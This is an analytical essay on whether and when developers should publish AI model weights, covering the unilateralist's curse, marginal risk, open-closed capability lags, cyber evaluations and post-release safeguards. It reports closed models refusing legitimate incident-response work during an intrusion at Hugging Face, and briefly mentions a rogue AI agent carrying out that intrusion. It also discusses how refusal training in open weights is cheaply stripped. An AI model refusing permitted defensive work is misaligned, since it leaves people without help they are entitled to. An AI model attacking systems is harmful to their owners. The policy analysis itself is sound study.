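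*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people. Some of the experiments were scenario studies with AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors and judges. The participants shared a goal but had different information about whether an action would further it. They usually acted too often, because they went ahead when their own information was only slightly favourable and gave too little weight to what others might know. Some held back for fear of being solely responsible for a bad result, which reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

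A chief executive deciding whether to publish a frontier model is in roughly that position, with few peers, high stakes and a well-known name. An anonymous leaker has much less blame to fear. The studies used hypothetical scenarios and small economic games, so they are better evidence of which way people err than of how often companies would.

### When acting alone turns out well

Many admired historical figures acted alone and against the wishes of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those colleagues and followed the result, as Bostrom and his coauthors recommend, he would have kept the papers secret. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), acknowledges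 that the principle of conformity also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, as examples of people who defied a group. It argues that such people already face prison, lawsuits or the loss of funding, and that a further rule in favour of conformity would make it even harder to find better ways of doing things. On this view, anyone who opposes an action should point to the specific harm it would do.

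Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the times when defiance worked and forget the times when it didn't. They also say the curse may once have offset an excessive respect for authority, which is weaker now that scientists win prizes for originality. In the 2013 version, they add that humanity may have been lucky, because its many separate gambles on new knowledge may have amounted to one large bet on science that turned out well. But they also concede there that if people are still too deferential, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

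The most important reply for AI is that the result depends on who belongs to the group. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. A vote among AI companies would leave out most people who would gain from open weights, such as university researchers and small companies, and most people whom misuse would hurt, because they have no frontier model to publish. The 2013 paper also warns that a norm of conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful, and gives the example of mafia bosses whose cartel would collapse if any of them acted alone. If the leading AI companies agreed to keep their weights private, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were preventing a disaster or protecting their profits.

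Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that society often already controls the problem. In one of the original paper's examples, nineteen advanced countries decide against cooling the planet with sulphate particles and a twentieth goes ahead. Armstrong thinks this unlikely because countries usually negotiate such decisions and share information and estimates in the process. His other example is a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. He argues that she should pass it on because the later stages of testing are meant to catch harmful drugs that earlier stages miss.

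Publishing weights is more like putting the drug straight on the market. A staged release supplies some of the missing tests, but those tests can't help once the files are public. Armstrong himself thought the curse remained serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has not yet built defences. He wrote that future AI would fit all three categories, though he did not think the AI of 2016 did.

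### How well the model fits weights

The model fits best when many people hold the same files. If 500 employees, testers and hosting staff had access to one set of weights, and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be 39%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a developer is more secure when fewer people have access, even if it trusts all of them.

Bostrom and colleagues' argument applies less well to companies, because each would release a different model. The argument assumes that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. The value of releasing weights can depend on the developer, since one may spend months preparing for hostile modification of its model and another may not prepare at all.

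Companies' errors are also not independent, because developers read the same research and often run similar tests. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for biological risks, it found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed comparably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. If such a test misses a danger, every company that relies on it will make the same mistake. The overlap is only partial, though. Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there is no common standard for when to release a model.

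Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse weaker but harder to correct. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) models a group of judges whose errors have a common part and an individual part. In this model, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a wrong release at V* = −1 is about 41% for five actors and 65% for twenty, compared with 58% and 97% if the errors are independent. If the errors are identical, the chance is 16% for any number of actors, because they all reach the same judgement.

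For the same reason, the actors have less to learn from one another. At a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote would still be wrong about 8% of the time however many people voted, whereas a large enough group with independent errors would almost never be wrong. Li and Hai also measured how 28 language models judged facts, code and mathematics, and found average correlations of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. These results are a warning to any developer that relies on a panel of AI models to check whether a release is safe, though they don't measure how closely companies agree about releases.

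Another difficulty is that developers disagree about values as well as facts. Microsoft's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), now has more than 200 signatories, who expect open models to help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while defences took years to build. Amodei wants tests before release to settle this disagreement about facts.

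Tests cannot settle the whole dispute. The letter also lists competition, customers' control over their own systems and American leadership as benefits of open weights. Amodei agrees with much of this, but people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how to weigh American leadership against a small chance of a pandemic. A Chinese developer presumably doesn't count American leadership as a benefit.

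When the actors have different values, there is no single V* for them all to estimate. The actor keenest to release still decides, so by any one person's standards there will still be too many harmful releases. The remedies work less well, because sharing evidence will not bring the actors to agree, and a developer has little reason to doubt its own judgement just because others want something different. Deference can still work if the actors accept the procedure as fair even when it goes against them.

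People who share the same values can also disagree about whether a release is harmful. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. For example, withholding a model can backfire if sophisticated attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do. The formula for the chance that somebody publishes a harmful model can't show that any particular model is harmful, so a critic of a release still has to make that case separately.

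The model also leaves out self-interest, which can encourage or discourage release. A company that profits from publishing will publish at a lower estimated public value. If each of five actors went ahead whenever its estimate was above −0.5 instead of 0, the chance of a release at V* = −1 would rise from 58% to 84%. A company with a lucrative closed model has the opposite incentive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of trying to shield its closed models from competition, which Amodei denied. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate.

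These motives weaken the argument about rational actors. Anna could learn a great deal from her colleagues' silence because only a bad signal would have kept them silent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably keep their best weights private for commercial reasons even if they thought releasing them was safe, so Meta or Moonshot can learn little about the danger from their restraint. The three companies could tell their rivals more by publishing their reasons and test results.

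Finally, developers face the choice again with every new model. In the table, a group of five actors has an 11% chance of releasing a model with a value of −2. With six such models, the chance that at least one was released would be about 50%. Developers could learn from repetition, and bidders in experiments do tend to overpay less as they gain experience. But bidders soon find out what the prize was worth, while a developer may never find out that criminals used its model, or may find out only after releasing several more.

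Commercial secrecy partly offsets the unilateralist's curse, but it also keeps safe models from being released, and it doesn't restrain companies that profit from publishing. Independent decisions can therefore lead to both too few useful releases and too many dangerous ones.

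## Does one more release matter if others will follow?

A developer that publishes a powerful model can argue that the release changes little because similar models are already available or soon will be. Whether that is true depends on what people could do without the new model and how soon someone else would have published an equally capable one.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* credits the concept to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. Many studies at that time tested only whether a model would help with a harmful task, such as planning a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much more a person could do with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine, and concluded that most research could not answer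 that question.

Suppose a model gives detailed instructions for an attack in 90% of tests, but people who attempt the attack succeed 10% of the time with existing tools and 11% with the model. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point. If an equally capable open-weight model is already on a hosting platform, releasing a second one adds almost no risk, because anyone who wants the capability can download the first.

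The defence is weaker when the existing model is closed. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared an open-weight Chinese model with American closed models. To compare raw capability, CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. With safeguards on, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. It also never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, and anyone who runs it privately can remove its remaining refusals. The fair comparison is therefore between the open model without its safeguards and the closed model with them, so an open model can add risk even if a closed one is more capable.

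Testers also have to agree on a baseline, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* warns is often difficult. A model may look dangerous compared with a search engine but harmless compared with last month's open-weight release. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Testers usually measure it by scoring an open model and finding out when closed models reached the same level.

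Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

This method is generous to open models. Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher score outright raises the average lag to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test.

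General scores can hide differences between fields. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program for weaknesses. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

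AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of the lag is four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

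Later results do not show the gap continuing to shrink. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Its weights were published in September, so a lag of six to seven months puts it level with the frontier of February or March 2026. Since then, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. On general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and the counts for two recent models were very different.

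| Source | Skills | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, averaged | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
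| AISI | Cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train towards public tests, and open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, some of which may serve a degraded version of an open model.

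CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Z.AI had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 61%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than the older Opus 4.6.

### What Kimi K3 could do

In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had already caught up. Kimi K3 is a useful test of that claim. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) released a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber skills a month later, four days before Moonshot published its weights.

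The testers tried K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In AISI's simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well behind the best American models at 28.5. The assessment does not include an estimate of the lag in months.

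K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If that rate held, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, and the simulated network has no defenders who might notice the failures. Still, an average score can understate the danger when attackers can keep trying.

Low prices make repeated attempts easier. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, a full run against the simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

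Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is more favourable to K3. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of the long attack scenarios in one of Irregular's test suites. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3 now has too, which suggests it reached that threshold around half a year after them. Irregular still found that the strongest closed models were much better at sustaining a long operation.

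An open model can match a closed model from a few months earlier and still not be close to the best closed model today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and this 3.4-month lag does not show when an open model would reach that level.

The lag also doesn't show how dangerous a capability is, because an open model can be months behind and still be good enough to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, and each cost about $1,000.

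### The cost of releasing earlier

Suppose that misuse of a capability causes 10 units of harm a month once the weights are public, and that defences will make it harmless five years from now. A release today leads to 600 units of harm. But if a rival would otherwise publish an equally capable model in four months, 560 of those units would happen anyway, so the earlier release adds only 40.

In general, a release that brings a capability forward by *m* months adds *m* × *h* of harm, where *h* is the harm per month. If the first months are unusually dangerous because defenders are unprepared, *h* should be the average for those months. The calculation assumes that defences arrive on a fixed date. If defenders would only start work after seeing attacks, an earlier release would mostly make the harm happen sooner rather than increase it.

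Releasing a model even a few months before a rival can do serious harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that these models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody publishes them and closed models have strong safeguards. Most of these deaths would come from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic, and the essay calls the figure very uncertain. If the estimate were right and a developer published four months before a rival, the earlier release would cause about 33,000 expected deaths.

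By the same reasoning, the benefits of a release are smaller too. The essay argues that open models help outside researchers make AI safer, and that this probably outweighs the deaths. But a developer that publishes four months before a rival can count only four months of that help.

For a developer deciding whether to publish, *m* is the time until somebody else would publish an equal open-weight model. This can be much shorter than the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 when K3's weights came out on 27 July, but Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than six weeks later. If GLM-5.3 matches K3 on the dangerous skills, K3's release made those skills openly available only a few weeks sooner. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best model, *m* would be the full lag of several months, or longer for a capability that open developers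 struggle to reproduce.

Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier. They want the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that exceed it, and lighter checks for models well below it. This is practical because the closed frontier is easy to identify. But the distance to the best existing open model also matters, because releasing a model well below the closed frontier could still add a lot of risk if it is far ahead of every other open model.

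### When nobody would have followed

If no one else would have released an equal model, the developer is responsible for all the later harm. Usually it cannot be sure whether anyone else would. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would publish in four months and a 10% chance that nobody would publish before defences arrive in five years, the expected extra exposure is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 60, or 9.6 months. The unlikely case contributes 6 of those months. A developer that justifies release by saying others will follow therefore needs to be very confident that they will.

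Open models have stayed within months of closed ones for several years, which gives some support for that confidence. But the average lag across many skills poorly predicts the lag on any one of them. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

A release can also change what others do. According to the essay on open-weight releases, published weights may reveal technical advances to rival developers. Those rivals may then reach the next capability sooner, so the harm from the release may go beyond making the first capability available months earlier. A developer might also publish its weights to avoid losing users to a competitor that has already done so. The competitor then cannot fairly cite that second release as evidence that its own made no difference.

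The reasoning can become circular when many developers use it. Imagine ten companies that would publish equal models four months apart. The first release adds four months of exposure, because the second company would have followed. The other nine add none, because an equal model is already out. The ten releases' separate effects total four months, yet the world is exposed for the full five years. Each company can be right about its own release, even though all ten could have prevented the entire harm by holding back together.

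### The ratchet

Most releases add a little capability beyond existing models, and then become part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose each release raises the risk of a serious attack by 5%, and every developer considers a 5% increase acceptable. After ten releases, the risk has risen by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), though no developer approved an increase of that size.

The baseline rises with each release, and no developer can lower it by withdrawing a model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They could do this by fixing a starting date and limiting the total increase from then on. With a limit of 20%, three releases of 5% would fit, but a fourth would exceed it because the increases compound.

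A fixed starting date also has problems. Better software, screening of DNA orders and other defences can reduce the risk over time, so a developer should count them too. A 63% increase in a tiny risk may matter less than a 5% increase in a large one. And if the first three developers use up a shared limit by publishing carelessly, the fourth may have to withhold a more useful model.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

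Some developers have built this reasoning into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm the release, publicly announce that it was lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards also had to remain more protective than the other developer's.

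Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the grounds that the company would then add little to the risk. Under Meta's framework of the same year, the test was whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model could become acceptable to release because another one already made the same catastrophe possible.

These clauses have a reasonable purpose, since a company that keeps an expensive safeguard may lose customers without making anyone safer if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI's conditions also reduce the danger of a race in which each company copies the rival with the weakest safeguards. But the requirement to be more protective than that rival is easy to meet when the rival has published its weights, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Much then depends on how honestly the company judges the overall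 risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cautions that companies' safety policies are largely untested and might not hold under pressure.

### Old weights can become more capable

A developer measures marginal risk at one point in time, but people can later find better ways to use the same weights. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had published the previous September. They trained it on 1,000 problems with worked-out reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and made it generate more reasoning before answering. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 27% to 57%.

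Alibaba could not have tested for this method before publishing, because nobody had yet described it. Neither could Meta before it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, because no public methods of this kind existed then. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the most a skilled and well-funded group could get out of the weights, and to ignore how the model behaves as released. That is a better test, but it can only include methods the testers know about.

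New methods that improve an old model usually work on newer ones too, so the improved old model may still add little to what is available. But this depends on developers continuing to release stronger models. If they stopped at some level of capability, people could keep improving the strongest weights already in circulation and might eventually pass that level without another release.

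## What would be lost if fewer weights were released?

Open weights help many people who have no wish to misuse them. Researchers can study how a model works, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and customers pay less. How much of this would be lost depends on which models stay closed. A rule that kept only the most capable ones private would leave thousands of others available, so it would mainly remove benefits that depend on the strongest models.

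### Research that needs the weights

Researchers studying a closed model can usually only type a prompt and read the answer. With the weights, they can also follow the calculation that produced the answer, change part of it and see what happens. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 papers published between 2019 and 2024 and found 258 that needed the weights. It identified eight ways of using a model in research. Five require the weights, including compressing a model and merging it with another. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings, mostly require them. The eighth, prompting, does not require them, and researchers who used closed models did almost nothing else.

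Some of this work concerns safety. In one paper, researchers edited individual layers of a model and found that even small changes could lead to harmful answers about biotechnology and finance. In another, a team used its knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time. Open weights also make results easier to check. If a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat past experiments on it. Governments benefit too. For example, CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.AI's permission.

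Closed developers could allow deeper study through structured access, but Miller and colleagues note that this could expose trade secrets and reduce revenue.

Most of the open models in the study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. A limit on near-frontier releases would therefore still allow most research of this kind, though outsiders could not properly study dangerous behaviour that appears only in the largest models. None of the open models in the study came with its training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that in 2025, for the first time, models without disclosed training data had more downloads than fully open-source ones.

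### Privacy and control

A hospital that uses a hosted model has to send patient records to another company, but with an open-weight model it can keep them on its own machines. Open weights are useful in the same way to a company that must keep its data in one country or off the internet.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, concludes that the organisations able to turn downloaded weights into a working service are an important but small part of the market. Taboga points out that running a model takes processors, specialist staff and monitoring. Many hospitals and banks also want a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong, and downloaded weights do not come with one.

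Customers that can run a model on their own servers gain some independence from companies and governments. For example, the US order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline could not have switched off a model on a customer's own server. But customers still rely on developers to publish new models, and Meta's temporary retreat from open release showed that developers can stop doing so.

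### Competition and price

Once a developer publishes weights without commercial restrictions, any company with enough processors can host the model. Competition between hosts then pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence.

MIT Sloan describes a similar study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found that open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones on release and cost 87% less. Customers would have saved about $25 billion a year by moving work to open models wherever it made sense. But in mid-2025 closed models still processed about 80% of the text on OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that a 10% price cut was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Many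 customers were evidently paying for reliability or convenience, or to avoid switching.

By July 2026 this had changed. Taboga estimated weekly use on OpenRouter in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The closed models in the table are those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
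|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share fell sharply in the last six months, but use of their closed models almost tripled. Cheaper models seem to have created a lot of new demand as well as attracting existing customers. The figures measure text rather than money, so they understate the position of companies that charge more. *State of AI* found that closed models tended to be used for the more valuable work.

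The savings are smaller near the frontier. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%. The same tests cost $712 with the less capable GLM-5.2. K3's figure is based on Moonshot's price before anyone else could host the model, so competition may have lowered it since. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar pattern a year earlier, with open models offering the best value at low and middle prices and closed models making the fewest errors. Limiting only the strongest releases would therefore preserve most of the current savings, at least at first.

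### Why defenders want comparable models

Attackers can trick a hosted model into helping them or remove the refusals from an open one. Security staff who follow a provider's rules have to accept its refusals. Much of their work looks like an attack, since they may have to show a model a malicious program to find out what it does, and they have to try to break into a network to test it. Supporters of open weights argue that defenders therefore need models that are as capable as the attackers' and that they can run without a provider's permission.

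The best-known example is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried commercial models, which blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

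Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. With its help, the company did in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, said the closed models had also been slower and more expensive, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

This is good evidence that open models can help defenders in an emergency. It also shows that keeping weights private does not prevent every attack, since OpenAI's own models carried this one out, including one the company had not released. But GLM-5.2 was good enough here despite being several months behind the frontier on cyber skills, so the case doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the strongest models. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face because it complied with requests, but this also helps attackers,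 as CAISI's tests of the same model showed. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Developers can also give vetted defenders special access to closed models. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions two such programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. These could reduce refusals, but a company would need approval before an attack began, and a small firm with no security team is unlikely to have applied. Approved companies would still have to send sensitive data to the developer.

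### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The success of Kimi K3 and reports that US officials might ban Chinese open-weight models prompted the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) said Microsoft had organised the letter and counted 235 signatories by 2 August, which by then included Amazon.

The signatories offer no figures for the economic benefits they expect from open weights. They also argue that relying on closed models is unsafe, because companies can miss problems that outsiders cannot detect and because a failure in one of a few widely used systems affects everyone. The letter as published by Microsoft compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. The comparison is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because someone who plans to misuse a model, unlike someone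 who wants a software fix, has no reason to switch to a safer version.

Many signatories have a financial interest in open weights. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so companies running open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit builds products on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the pressure on prices. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, may be worried that the government will decide which models companies can offer. The large number of signatures therefore adds little support to the arguments, though these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

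Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Publishing weights hardly affects that danger, since such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. His second fear is that people will misuse models in cyber or biological attacks, or that models will act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights can be riskier than closed ones in these cases.

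He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also has a financial interest in this, since it earns its money from closed models and the first two measures would hold back Chinese competitors that publish their models' weights.

Both sides oppose a ban and accept that nobody can recall released weights. Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. Both sides would deal with improper distillation through targeted laws and contracts.

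Hugging Face and Amodei disagree about whether wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. Both could be right, since Hugging Face's experience concerns software and Amodei's example is a pandemic. But the same model may be useful in both areas, so a developer that releases its weights to help security staff may also help someone who wants to make a pandemic virus.

They also disagree about how much evidence a restriction needs. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm is reasonable when a product can be recalled, but released weights can't be, so proof of harm may come too late to act on. Tests can also be wrong, and a rule that relied on a poor test could block a useful model.

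### Who gains power?

Limits on release would give closed developers more power. If nobody could download a capable model, a few companies would decide who could use one, for what purposes and at what price. A government could then control access by pressuring those companies.

A limit on open models would concentrate power more if it stayed fixed than if it rose as defences improved. If a rule froze open models at their present level while closed ones kept improving, a lag of four months would grow to 16 months after a year. Open models could still do today's work cheaply, but anyone who needed newer abilities would have to buy them from a closed developer.

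Publishing the largest models doesn't spread power evenly either. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.4 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model in memory takes at least 18 H100s. At $25,000 each, they would cost $450,000. A university or medium-sized company could afford that, but most people would have to use K3 through a host. K3's licence gives Moonshot a say over which large hosts can offer it.

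Taboga argues that customers buy a service that combines the weights with processors, search and other tools, software to direct the model, and guarantees about security and support. Free weights can therefore benefit companies that supply the other parts, such as Nvidia. In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap open-weight model R1 made investors fear that demand for chips would fall, and Nvidia's shares dropped 17% in a few days. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

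The stock market's reaction to K3 fits this account. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, fell 35% and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 6.5% and Microsoft lost 0.5%. Taboga cautions that other news also moved prices, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Still, a strong new open model probably threatens companies that sell little besides models more than it threatens companies that also own data centres and have millions of customers.

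Released weights most clearly increase the independence of organisations that have the hardware to run a near-frontier model but could not train one. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, for example, could keep running K3 whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government later decided. Such a centre would lose more from a limit on near-frontier releases than someone with a laptop, who could not run the model anyway.

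## What safeguards and remedies still work after release?

A criminal who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it, just as a supercomputing centre can. CBS News reported that when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported their accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot could not do any of this with a copy of K3 on somebody else's machine.

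Hosted services also use separate programs to screen requests and answers. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing them because they prevent some accidental misuse, deter unskilled wrongdoers and give other companies a starting point for their own safety systems. Repairs likewise reach only the people who install them, and the flaw may remain in thousands of derivative models.

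The safety training inside the model is the only one of the developer's own measures that still applies after release. Much therefore depends on safeguard durability, which is how well built-in safety measures survive modification by others. Refusal training is not durable, because people can remove it cheaply and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken it by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, yet hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release. Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, or by training a finished model to resist tampering.

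### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning, which should be harder than reviving knowledge the model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens from either a full collection of text or a filtered one.

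The filter had two stages. A simple search looked for terms taken from about 24,000 specialist biology documents. Any text containing at least two of these terms went to a small language model, which checked whether it was about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the search had flagged, between 8% and 9% of the training documents. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

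The team used public multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. A model can do well on these questions without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing. To correct for this, the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version that did not show the options together. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

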